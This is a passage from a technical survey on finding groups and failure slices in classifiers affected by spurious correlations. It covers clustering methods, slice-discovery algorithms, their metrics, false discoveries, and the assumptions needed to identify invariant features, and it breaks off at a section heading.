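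In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA and ran k-means on its representations of the training images, without separating the classes first. They then measured purity, the share of a cluster's images that have its most common class or attribute value. With four clusters, purity was 95.6% for hair colour and 96.5% for gender. With sixteen, it was 97.0% and 97.8%. The gender figures are more striking, because a single cluster of all the images would already have a purity of 85% for hair colour but only 58% for gender, and the network was trained without gender labels.

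Misplacing the smallest group barely lowers purity, though. Blond men are 0.85% of the training images. If the clusters separated non-blond men from non-blond women perfectly but put every blond man with the blond women, purity for gender would still be 99.1%.

When at least 90% of a cluster belongs to one class, Le and colleagues treat its members from other classes as likely minority examples, such as a blond man among dark-haired men. They combine these images with others drawn evenly from the clusters to make a small, class-balanced training set. Retraining only the final layer on this set raised worst-group accuracy from 49.7% to 67.7% on CelebA, but only from 74.9% to 75.5% on Waterbirds. Their full method reached 89.7% on CelebA and 82.5% on Waterbirds, but it also removes about half of the network's weights, which it chooses using a loss that pushes images in the same cluster apart.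 The selected images therefore account for only part of the gain.

*Let Samples Speak* needs no clustering algorithm, because it compares each example's distance to its own class centre with its distance to the other class's centre. The paper gives a simple model of when this works. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the spurious attribute $a$ matches it with probability $\rho$, and the representation is $x = (Ba,\ y,\ \delta)$, where $B$ is the strength of the spurious feature and $\delta$ is noise. The centre of class $y$ is then $((2\rho-1)By,\ y,\ 0)$, and the squared distance to an example's own centre minus the squared distance to the other centre is

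$$-4\big[(2\rho-1)B^2\,ay + 1\big].$$

For a bias-aligned example, $ay = 1$ and this is always negative, so the example is closer to its own centre. For a bias-conflicting one, $ay = -1$, and the example is closer to the other centre only if

$$(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1.$$

At a correlation of 95%, the spurious feature must be 1.05 times as strong as the core feature, but at 60% it must be 2.24 times as strong. The centres also have to come from data that contains the correlation. In the Waterbirds validation set, where $\rho$ is 50%, the model predicts that every bird is closer to its own centre.

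In this model, core features are equally clear in every example. But in a real representation, an odd-looking waterbird on water might also be closer to the landbird centre. The groups are still informative on Waterbirds, where the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.1% with them and 74.0% with random images instead.

*ExMap* clusters explanation heatmaps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. It makes them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's output and passes it back through the layers, giving each unit a share based on its contribution. It then divides the heatmaps of all classes together using spectral clustering, which groups images by their links to similar ones. Each pair of a class and a cluster becomes a group. *ExMap* argues that heatmaps should leave out information that the final prediction doesn't use, such as a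 bird's pose, which representations include. Heatmaps probably suit attributes with their own place in the image, such as a background, better than attributes that occupy the same pixels as the core feature.

*ExMap* clusters the validation set. In the Waterbirds validation set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so the algorithm doesn't have to find a group that makes up only 5% of its class. That may account for some of its lead over GEORGE, which clusters the training set.

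In *Targeted Data Generation*, He, Ribeiro and Khani (2023) compared representations of text more directly. They clustered validation examples in three ways: by general-purpose sentence embeddings, by the classifier's own representations, and by those representations with the added rule that a cluster may contain only one label. They then trained the classifier further on part of each high-error cluster and measured the change in accuracy on the rest of it. If a cluster reflects a real weakness that more data can fix, training on some of its members should improve accuracy on the others.

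On a two-class version of MultiNLI, the average gain was 0.1 points for clusters from general embeddings, 2.8 for clusters from the classifier's representations, 4.3 with the one-label rule and $-0.1$ for random clusters. Errors were spread almost randomly over the clusters from general embeddings, which followed sentence content rather than the classifier's weaknesses. On film reviews, the one-label rule gained 13.2 points within clusters but lost 19.3 points on the data as a whole. He et al. think that training on a one-label cluster mostly makes the model predict that label more often. Clusters formed within a class also contain only one label, so a gain on them needs checking against the other class.

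### Slice discovery

Slice discovery is the search for coherent sets of examples on which a trained model does badly. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define it with a slicing function $g(x,y)$, which equals 1 for examples in the slice and 0 for all others. The slice must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid g = 1] > \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \epsilon,$$

where $\ell$ is the model's loss and $\epsilon$ is the smallest gap that matters. It should also be as coherent as possible, so that a person can understand what its members share.

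Searching for slices with low accuracy is a different task from partitioning a class. A partition puts every example in exactly one group, including those the model classifies well. Slices may overlap, leave out most of the data, and contain several classes. For example, a photograph of a waterbird on land at night could belong to both a "night" slice and a "land" slice, while a daytime photograph of a waterbird on water belongs to neither. Slices are useful for finding failures, but they don't form a partition that group DRO could use directly. An evaluator also can't treat their low accuracy as an independent finding, because the search selected them for having low accuracy.

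*Domino* (2022) looks for slices in the embeddings of a model like CLIP, which places images and text in a shared space. Its mixture model groups images with similar embeddings and similar classifier errors. *Domino* needs only the classifier's predictions, so it works on classifiers available only through an online service. These embeddings probably favour things that captions mention, such as snow or a beach, over faint patterns that only the classifier has learned.

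### Searching for compact slices

Yu and colleagues try to measure coherence without any group labels. They compute CLIP embeddings of the validation images and connect each image to its nearest neighbours. If $q_{ij}$ is 1 when image $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of image $i$, and 0 otherwise, the manifold compactness of a slice $S$ is

$$\mathrm{MC}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j \in S} q_{ij},$$

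the average number of an image's neighbours that are also in the slice. The name comes from the idea that images lie on a curved surface, or manifold, within the embedding space, where distances are only reliable between close neighbours. On CelebA, compactness always rose when Yu and colleagues narrowed a set by hair colour or gender. Variance, a more familiar measure of spread, didn't always fall. It was 36.2 for blond people and 39.6 for blond men.

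Their algorithm, MCSD, gives every image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n.$$

The first sum is larger when the chosen images have high loss, the second is larger when they are neighbours, and $\alpha$ limits the slice to a chosen share of the $n$ images. The images with the highest weights form the slice. Suppose the slice can hold three images. Three images with a loss of 2 each, none of them neighbours, score 6. Three images that are all neighbours, with a loss of 1.5 each, score $4.5 + 6\lambda$, so the algorithm selects them if $\lambda$ is above 0.25. To find another slice, one removes the first and runs the search again.

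For blond people in CelebA, the network's accuracy was 33.8% on the slice and 76.4% on the whole class. The sampled images from the slice all showed men. More than half of the images from *Domino*'s slice also showed men, but the pattern was harder to see.

On chest X-rays of healthy patients, accuracy was 63.3% on the slice and 91.0% overall, and the sampled images from the slice were all taken from the left side. This doesn't establish that the network does badly on side views in general, because MCSD selected these images partly for their high loss and may have left out many side views that the network classified correctly.

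### Building slices from concepts

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use a different kind of classifier, a concept bottleneck model. It first predicts a list of concepts that people have annotated, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the validation images that the model misclassifies. For each concept $i$, with predicted probability $\hat c_i$, calculate how much the class prediction $\hat y$ would change if someone set the concept to absent (0) or present (1):

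$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y) + \hat c_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y).$$

Keep the concepts with the highest average score in each class.

2. Cluster the misclassified images by the model's scores for these concepts, using a Gaussian mixture. Two extra loss terms favour slices whose members have the same true concepts and the same predicted ones.

3. Change each concept again and measure how much an image's membership of the slice changes. The concepts with the largest effect describe the slice.

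One slice in Waterbirds consisted of landbirds that the model called waterbirds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of the birds annotated as medium-sized are waterbirds, which made size a shortcut too. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone couldn't explain these mistakes. In another slice, the model predicted all the main concepts correctly, but they occurred together too rarely in training for it to learn the combination. The method can therefore help researchers tell whether errors come from a wrongly predicted concept or a rare combination, which they can't tell from a low group score alone.

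### Using language models to name groups

People still have to work out what the images in a slice have in common, and several methods use a vision-language model to suggest an answer. *Domino* starts with a large collection of phrases, embeds them in the same space as the images, and picks those closest to the slice. LADDER instead uses text to find candidate slices. According to *CASPER* (2026), it retrieves sentences about attributes that contribute to mistakes, and images that don't match those attributes become the candidates.

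A plausible phrase may not describe the cause of the errors. When Konforti and colleagues applied *Domino*'s naming step to a slice of misclassified women, the explanation it produced for the errors was "man", while another method produced "native". The naming model has its own biases and no access to how the classifier reached its prediction.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, reverse the order by naming possible failures first and then testing them. They work on object detection, where a model has to locate objects as well as name them. They use a language model to generate hypotheses such as "bicycle lying on the ground", partly from its general knowledge and partly from captions of the images. They then prompt a vision-language model to judge whether each object fits the hypothesis, and use the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as a matching score. They count a hypothesis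 as a real failure pattern if errors become more common as the score rises. They prefer this to a cutoff on the error rate, because a group can have many errors simply from being noisy or from the vision-language model mislabelling its members.

Their default test is met if any window of the scores above 0.5 has an upward slope greater than 0.2. This may be too lenient, because windows can be as small as five objects. With scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, a single error at 0.93 gives a slope of 10. They also tried a stricter test, which requires a statistically significant rank correlation of at least 0.5.

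For evaluation, three computer vision researchers defined 21 kinds of detection failure from several models' mistakes, and annotators marked the objects that fitted them. On average, 73% of the new method's top ten matches for a failure were right, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. However, Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers everywhere outside the defined failures, which makes scoring cleaner but removes the scattered errors that could produce false discoveries in practice.

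### Scores against planted groups

The usual test of a slice discovery method is to run it on data where researchers already know a group on which the model fails. Precision at 10 takes the ten images that most strongly belong to each slice and counts how many come from the known group. Each known group is matched with the slice that scores highest, and the result is averaged over the known groups. Matched group frequency, or MGF, is the precision of the whole matched slice, averaged in the same way:

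$$\mathrm{MGF} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{|S_{\alpha(i)} \cap S_i^*|}{|S_{\alpha(i)}|},$$

where $S_i^*$ is one of $t$ known groups and $S_{\alpha(i)}$ is the slice matched to it. If a slice has 200 images, 40 of them are landbirds on water, and these include nine of its top ten, its precision at 10 is 0.9 but its MGF is only 0.2. Neither measure reflects recall, so a slice of ten landbirds on water would score 1 on both even if it missed more than a hundred others.

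Precision at 10 also favors methods that return many slices. If a group makes up 5% of the data, a slice of ten random images has an expected precision of 0.05, but the best of 20 such slices has an expected precision of about 0.21.

Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on dcbench, a collection of 886 trained models with planted slices. The slices come from a spurious correlation, a rare subclass or wrong labels. Spotlight looks for dense regions of high loss, and PlaneSpot clusters embeddings together with information about errors.

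| Precision at 10 | Correlation | Rare subclass | Wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| *Domino* | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

Even the best method put fewer than five images from a planted correlation slice in its top ten on average. MCSD also had the highest compactness, but it maximises compactness, so precision is better evidence. Methods with higher precision generally had higher compactness too, which gives some support for using compactness when no group labels exist.

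Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with other methods on four datasets. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, and the spurious attribute is whether the setting is indoors or outdoors. In MNIST-Sum, the model adds two digits, and the planted failures involve a missing colour cue and a rare pair of digits. HiBug2 tags images and searches for combinations of tags with many errors. The table gives precision at 10 followed by MGF, averaged over five runs, for models that learned the concepts before the classes.

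| Dataset | *Domino* | GEORGE | HiBug2 | k-means | CB-SLICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.11 / 0.03 | 0.78 / 0.70 |
| CelebA | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.92 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.95 / 0.90 |

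CB-SLICE has the highest MGF throughout and ties with GEORGE on precision for MetaShift, but it had an advantage because the annotated concepts included the planted attributes, such as the background in Waterbirds and the colour red in MNIST-Sum. It still had to find which of the many annotated concepts mattered.

CB-SLICE also clusters only the model's errors, which Konforti and colleagues give as a likely reason for its lead. Suppose the minority is 5% of a class, and a model gets 99% of the majority and 70% of the minority right. Then 61% of the errors in that class come from the minority, so even a random selection of them would have an MGF of about 0.61. That is more than twice what any competing method scored on Waterbirds in the table. A fairer comparison would have every method cluster the same errors.

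### Whether people can use the slices

Planted groups test only for failures that researchers already know about. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether slices help people find failures that nobody has listed. They showed 15 participants 40 slices that *Domino* and PlaneSpot had produced for an object detection model, along with random selections of the model's mistakes as a baseline. For each set of images, participants described a group on which they thought the model did badly, which produced 180 hypotheses.

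Johnson and colleagues then checked each hypothesis on other images. They used CLIP to find candidate matches for the description, confirmed up to 40 by hand, and compared the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on typical images of the same object. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy on the described group was lower by more than a set threshold.

Participants were more likely to write a correct description when they saw slices from *Domino* or PlaneSpot than when they saw random mistakes. But a description's correctness had no significant association with the number of images in the slice that matched it. Participants also often described the same slice differently.

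The finding about matching images suggests that coherence alone is not an adequate test. As with the side-view X-rays, a slice of 20 missed stop signs in snow may leave out hundreds of others in snow that the model detected.

### False discoveries in a search over groups

A search through many candidate groups will find some that look bad by chance. This is related to the bias of a minimum over groups, but the problem here is picking the wrong group.

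Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, demonstrate this with a simulation of just two groups. Their search is for groups whose values of some outcome are distributed differently from those of the population, and many existing methods rank such groups by

$$\text{score} = \text{share of the population} \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{group}\,\|\,\text{population}).$$

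Group A makes up 8% of the population and has a divergence from it of about 0.25, so its true score is 0.02. Group B makes up 15% and has exactly the same distribution as the population, so its true score is zero. B scored higher than A in more than 20% of 300 trials, each with 30 observations from A and 57 from B. A finite sample never matches the population exactly, so B's estimated divergence is above zero, and the score multiplies this error by B's larger share. Weighting by size, which is meant to protect against unreliable small groups, here favored the group with no real difference.

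The same thing happens with accuracy, and more candidates make it worse. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate on one real slice and 90% accurate on each of 100 others, with 30 test examples in every slice. Each of the others has a 2.6% chance of producing seven or more errors, which is an observed accuracy of 77% or less. The chance that at least one of the 100 does this badly is 93%. The slice with the lowest observed accuracy is therefore quite likely to be one with nothing wrong.

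As with the worst group, fresh data helps distinguish real slices from those that looked bad by chance. If a slice looked bad by chance, the classifier has only a 2.6% probability of making seven or more errors on 30 new examples from it. For the real slice, that probability is still only 39%, because 30 examples are too few to measure its accuracy well. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues resampled real datasets, estimates for groups with fewer than 50 training examples remained very unstable, even on held-out data.

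New examples must also be assigned to the slice without regard to whether the model gets them wrong. He and colleagues did this by assigning new sentences to the nearest existing cluster. On their version of MultiNLI, average accuracy on ten high-error clusters was 60.6% in the new data, compared with 93.5% overall, so the weakness persisted. A CB-SLICE slice can't be tested this way as it stands, because it contains only errors. A test would have to apply the slice's description to all new images, including the ones the model gets right.

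## What must be assumed to find groups without group labels

Fresh test data can confirm that a model does badly on an inferred group, but not that the attribute that defines the group is spurious, because that depends on what the label is supposed to mean. Every method for inferring groups therefore assumes something beyond the images and their labels.

### Two readings of the same data

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 images of coloured digits with the labels 0 and 1, and some of the labels are wrong. The shape of the digit agrees with the label in 800 images. The colour, red for 0 and green for 1, also agrees with the label in 800. The two kinds of disagreement occur independently and equally often in both classes, which gives these counts:

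| | Colour agrees | Colour disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape agrees | 640 | 160 |
| Shape disagrees | 160 | 40 |

Anna thinks the labels record which digit somebody drew, so she calls colour spurious and wants groups that separate the usual colours from the unusual ones. Ben thinks they record which ink the person used, so he calls shape spurious and wants groups that separate the usual shapes from the unusual ones.

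An algorithm that receives only the images and labels has the same input in both cases, so it can't give both Anna and Ben the right groups. It could return both partitions, but Anna and Ben would still have to choose. More images wouldn't help, because both readings predict the same proportions at any sample size.

The choice of groups has a large effect on worst-group accuracy. A classifier that uses only shape is right on 80% of the images in each of Anna's groups (640 of 800 with the usual colour, 160 of 200 with the unusual one), so its worst-group accuracy is 80%. In Ben's groups, it scores 100% where the shape agrees with the label and 0% where it doesn't, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

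### Environments and invariance

The environments that EIIL infers stand in for real ones. A real environment is a set of examples collected under the same conditions, such as one hospital's X-rays or one year's photographs. A feature is invariant if its relationship with the label is the same in every environment, as core features are supposed to be. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that the literature has no single definition of an invariant feature, and uses the term for the direct causes of the label.

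Environment labels could settle the dispute between Anna and Ben. Suppose half the images came from one school and half from another. If shape agrees with the label 80% of the time in both schools, while colour agrees 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other, then shape is invariant and Anna is right. If the figures for shape and colour are swapped, Ben is right. Without a record of which school each image came from, both cases give the table above.

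*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) uses the same numbers for graphs, such as molecules, with an invariant part and a spurious part. It proves that any learning algorithm fails in at least one of the two cases.

The two features don't have to be equally predictive. In an example from Lin and colleagues, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. Colour could be spurious, with 80% agreement in one environment and 90% in the other, while shape stays at 75%. Or colour could be invariant at 85%, with shape at 80% and 70%. The mixed data are again identical. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that for any joint distribution of inputs and labels produced by a process of this kind, another process gives the same distribution but has different invariant features, including at least one that was spurious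 in the original.

They then built both versions with handwritten digits. The spurious feature agreed with the label for only 10% of test examples. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) was given the true environments. It looks for a representation on which a single final classifier is the best choice in every environment.

| Test accuracy | Shape is core | Colour is core |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
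| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the core feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Training accuracy was about 86% in both tasks with ordinary training, and 73% and 74% with EIIL. Each method apparently learned much the same classifier in both tasks, based mostly on colour for ordinary training and mostly on shape for EIIL. The feature treated as spurious in the test differed between the tasks.

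Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions to make the problem solvable. First, every spurious feature's relationship with the label differs between at least two training environments. Second, either the core or the spurious features correlate more strongly with the label, and it is the same kind in every environment. They argue that these assumptions resolve the counterexample from Lin and colleagues. But in that example colour is the stronger feature in every environment under both readings, so both satisfy the second assumption. Somebody still has to decide whether the stronger feature is the core one. Chen and colleagues' method uses an assistant model for this, and that model has to be sensitive to the spurious part.

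### What extra information has to look like

Lin and colleagues' own solution, ZIN, uses an additional variable $Z$ recorded with every example, such as its date or location. The method learns a function that assigns examples to $K$ environments on the basis of $Z$ alone. It then compares a shared final classifier $\omega$ with a separate classifier $\omega_k$ for each environment:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega, \Phi) - R_k(\omega_k, \Phi)\big],$$

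where $R_k$ is the loss in environment $k$ and $\Phi$ is the representation. The penalty is large if the environments need different classifiers, which suggests that $\Phi$ contains an unstable feature. ZIN chooses the environments to make the penalty large and the representation to keep both the penalty and the ordinary loss small.

Writing $H$ for the uncertainty that remains about the label, Lin and colleagues give two conditions for this to work:

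- For every division into environments $\rho(Z)$, the core features $X_v$ satisfy $H(y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(y \mid X_v)$. In words, the environment adds no information about the label to someone who already knows the core features.
- For every spurious feature $X_s$, some division satisfies $H(y \mid X_s) - H(y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C$ for a constant $C > 0$. In words, at least one division reveals that the feature's relationship with the label varies.

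The ZIN paper proves that, under a few technical assumptions, these conditions are sufficient for ZIN to select exactly the core features, and that ZIN can fail if either condition is false. The proof covers selecting from a list of separate features, or from linear combinations of them, but not from features that a deep network extracts from an image.

A partition computed from the images and labels can violate the first condition. In the thought experiment, one could put the 800 images whose shape agrees with the label into one environment and the other 200 into a second. Shape would then always agree with the label in the first environment and never in the second, so it would look as unstable as possible. The same could be done with colour, so a search that can use the labels can make either feature look spurious.

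An exception is when the core feature always agrees with the label, because then there are no disagreements to separate and no partition can make the feature look unstable. Waterbirds comes close to this, apart from its mislabelled songbirds. But relying on this exception requires an assumption about how someone produced the labels.

Lin and colleagues tested ZIN on smile recognition in CelebA, where gender was the spurious attribute. They withheld the gender labels and used other annotations, such as "young" and "eyeglasses", as $Z$. With one annotation, accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6%, the same as with ordinary training. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM with environments based on gender. In classifying land cover from satellite data, with test regions in Africa, location worked better than climate as $Z$ (66.1% versus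 62.5%). Lin and colleagues say this is because climate contains information about the land cover, which violates the first condition.

### Criteria for valid groups

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* also gives two necessary criteria for invariance across inferred groups to remove a spurious feature, assuming that core and spurious features are independent within each class. The groups here contain both classes, so they serve as environments.

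"Label balance" requires the ratio between the classes to be the same in every group. Otherwise even a core feature's relationship to the label looks unstable. Suppose a digit's shape implies an 80% probability that its label is 1 when the labels 0 and 1 are equally common. By Bayes' rule, that probability rises to 92% in a group with three times as many ones as zeros, and falls to 57% in a group with three times as many zeros as ones. A method that looks for stable relationships would penalise shape, although the shapes within each class haven't changed.

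Dividing Waterbirds into aligned and conflicting examples satisfies this criterion almost exactly, since both training groups have 3.3 landbirds per waterbird. The same division of CelebA fails, with 2.9 non-blond people for every blond person among the aligned images and 52 among the conflicting ones. The groups that EIIL inferred on MultiNLI also fail, because the ratio between two of the labels is 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other.

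"Falsity exposure" is the assumption that a function of the spurious features can have the same relationship with the label in every group only if it is unrelated to the label. If this assumption fails, a classifier can use some function of the spurious features to predict the label without any penalty.

This criterion can fail with only two spurious attributes. Suppose colour agrees with the label in 90% of 1,000 images and a small patch in the corner agrees in 80%, independently within each class. A model that uses only these two attributes follows colour whenever they conflict, so it misclassifies the 100 images whose colour disagrees with the label. The patch agrees with the label in 720 of the 900 images the model classifies correctly and in 80 of the 100 it misclassifies. The rate is 80% in both groups, so the patch passes the test for a core feature.

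The paper confirmed this on digits with both attributes, where a classifier that used only shape would have scored 75%. Ordinary training scored 50.6% and IRM with the exact aligned and conflicting groups scored 50.7%, so inferring those groups perfectly would not have helped. The paper's own method repeatedly splits the data by the output of a biased reference model until that output barely predicts the label within each part, then reweights the classes to balance them. Combined with IRM, this method scored 62.5%. The reference model must capture every spurious attribute and no core feature, so choosing it requires prior knowledge.

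### Spurious features that don't vary

Even known environments don't help if the spurious correlation is the same in all of them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove this for a linear model with normally distributed features. The label is a weighted sum of the core features plus noise, and the spurious features in environment $e$ are

$$X_{\text{sp}}^{(e)} = \mu^{(e)} y + \eta^{(e)},$$

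where $\eta^{(e)}$ is noise. If $\mu^{(e)}$ is the same in every environment, then $P(y \mid X_{\text{sp}})$ is also the same in every environment, so the spurious features pass the invariance test. No sample size changes this, because the true distributions agree.

For example, if every hospital inserted chest drains in the same share of its pneumothorax patients, and drains were equally rare among other patients at every hospital, then we couldn't tell from invariance alone that drains are spurious, even with X-rays from a hundred hospitals.

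Zhou and colleagues also show that the core features can be identified if the differences between environments cover every spurious direction. Covering five spurious directions takes at least six environments. Under further assumptions, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ measures how much the spurious features differ between environments. In their simulations, which by default had 4 core features among 20, increasing $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of core features correctly selected from 20%, about what guessing would give, to 100%.

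Their results on coloured digits are weaker evidence. When $\gamma$ rose from 0 to 0.8, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 61% to 84%, but ordinary training, which doesn't use environments, also improved, from 54% to 76%. The change in the data probably made the task itself easier.

### The argument from simplicity bias

None of these results rules out help from the training process. The impossibility theorem applies to whatever a method can infer from the data without further assumptions, and a neural network adds one by learning some features more readily than others. The argument behind most error-based methods has three premises:

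1. The spurious attribute is easier to learn than the core feature.
2. A network learns the easier feature first.
3. The network's early outputs therefore separate the examples that agree with the spurious attribute from those that conflict with it.

If all three assumptions are true, we can use training behaviour to decide between Anna and Ben. In the digits example, a network would learn colour before shape, so the method would give Anna's answer.

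Premise 2 has the most theoretical support. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analyse a network with two layers. Early in training, the contributions of the core feature $v_c$ and the spurious feature $v_s$ to the output grow in proportion to

$$\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n},$$

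where $n_c$ is the size of class $c$, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of examples with the spurious feature in that class and in the other class. A feature that is strong and nearly exclusive to one class therefore dominates the output. They also prove that, somewhat later, a core feature that is much noisier than the spurious one contributes little to the output for majority examples, even if it predicts the class better.

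*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a harder core feature. The label depends on whether two coordinates have different signs, so neither coordinate is informative alone. A third coordinate usually matches the label, and the examples where it doesn't are the minority. The network learns the third coordinate first, at an exponential rate. If the minority becomes rare enough as the number of coordinates grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the core feature alone. When the minority's share is fixed, the paper's preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the core feature without forgetting the spurious one.

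These proofs show what happens if the spurious feature is simpler, but they don't establish premise 1, which depends on what the label means. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) found that the shortcuts in datasets such as Waterbirds and CelebA were less predictive than the core features but more available to the network, where availability is a measure related to how quickly the network learns a feature. This supports premise 1 for these datasets, but researchers use them as benchmarks largely because networks are known to fail on them.

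The version of the digits task with colour as the core feature is a counterexample to premise 1. Inferring groups with EIIL scored 17.8% there, far below the 80.1% from ordinary training. XRM failed in the same way on similar tasks. When Nam and colleagues trained networks to name the colour, the losses of aligned and conflicting examples were almost indistinguishable throughout training, which is why the training signal disappears.

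Users without group labels don't know whether the core feature is the easier one, in which case ordinary training arguably does well already and they don't need to infer groups. If they infer groups in that case anyway, testing on those groups won't reveal the mistake, because the groups would be formed as if colour were the shortcut, and a classifier that had switched to shape would score well.

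Premise 3 can fail even when the other two are true. Suppose two spurious attributes each agree with the label 90% of the time, but one is twice as strong as the other and therefore easier to learn. If the formula from Yang and colleagues applies to each of them, the stronger one contributes four times as much to the early output. Counting the weaker contribution as 1, and giving the core feature the same strength as the weaker attribute, the core feature contributes 1.25. The output in favour of the correct label is then as follows:

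| Stronger attribute | Weaker attribute | Output | Early prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| agrees | agrees | 6.25 | right |
| agrees | conflicts | 4.25 | right |
| conflicts | agrees | −1.75 | wrong |
| conflicts | conflicts | −3.75 | wrong |

The errors are exactly the examples that conflict with the stronger attribute. The weaker attribute still agrees with the label 90% of the time among both the errors and the correct predictions, so this partition doesn't expose it. Running the search again on the final model might find it. But a search that keeps removing the easiest remaining feature will eventually reach the core feature, so someone has to decide when to stop.

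If the spurious feature and the label are 100% correlated in training, there are no conflicting examples to find. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) demonstrates this with images that have a simple digit in the top half and a harder core feature in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%.

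### What a validation set or a second dataset supplies

Many methods that train without group labels still use a small validation set that has them. According to *ShortcutProbe* (2025), these labels are needed to specify which biases to address. The thought experiment lacks this information. Suppose Anna records the colour of 100 validation images, 20 of which have the unusual colour for their label. A model that uses shape should get about 16 of those 20 right, and one that uses colour gets none, so even this small set is enough to tell them apart. If Ben recorded shape instead, the same procedure would favour the model that uses colour.

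The validation labels are only useful for choosing among the models the method produces, and they don't assign training images to groups. They also don't cover attributes that nobody recorded. In the example with colour and a patch, a model that relied on the patch would be equally accurate on usual and unusual colours, so colour labels wouldn't reveal the problem.

A method can use variation between two datasets instead of a named attribute, as Han and Zou's does with its comparison data. The two datasets act as environments with known labels. The method must then assume that the core feature has the same relationship with the class in both datasets, while every spurious feature's relationship with the class differs between them. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) also assumes that spurious features cannot exactly compensate for a missing core feature.

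Data from two environments may not be enough to identify the invariant features. In a simulation in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two environments left two possible sets of invariant features: one feature alone, or that feature and a second one. A third environment ruled out the pair. Unlabelled images provide even less information, because core and spurious features are equally useful for modelling the inputs (*Active Learning of Robust Models*, 2026).

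### Assumptions and how to check them

Some of the assumptions can be tested by inspecting or editing a modest number of images. For each one, the table lists an observation that would count against it.

| Kind of inferred group | Assumption | Observation against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors of a biased or early-stopped model | The model follows the spurious attribute and largely ignores the core feature | Swapping the background rarely changes its predictions, or most of its errors have wrong labels |
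| Environments that most violate invariance | The reference model uses only spurious features, and the division exposes all of them | The class ratios differ, or a known spurious attribute predicts the label equally well in both environments |
| Attribute inferred from a comparison dataset | Only spurious relationships differ between the datasets | A classifier that sees only the cut-out object has a different accuracy in each dataset |
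| Environments based on time, place or other records | The record adds nothing about the label once the core features are known | Adding the record improves a classifier that already uses the core features well |
| Clusters of representations within a class | The spurious attribute is a main source of variation within the class | Members of a cluster share a pose or species, and their backgrounds are mixed |
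| Examples closer to another class's centre | The spurious feature outweighs the core feature in the representation | Changing the background doesn't move an image towards the other centre |
| Clusters of explanation heatmaps | The spurious attribute changes where the model's evidence lies in the image | Changing the attribute changes the prediction but leaves the heatmap almost the same |
| Compact slices with many errors | The members share a feature that causes the errors | New images with that feature have normal accuracy |

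## How the choice of groups affects training and the comparison of methods

Even when a group's labels are accurate and the classifier really does perform poorly on it, it can be the wrong group to train on. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* by changing only the groups and keeping the data and training methods the same.

### A disparity caused by another attribute

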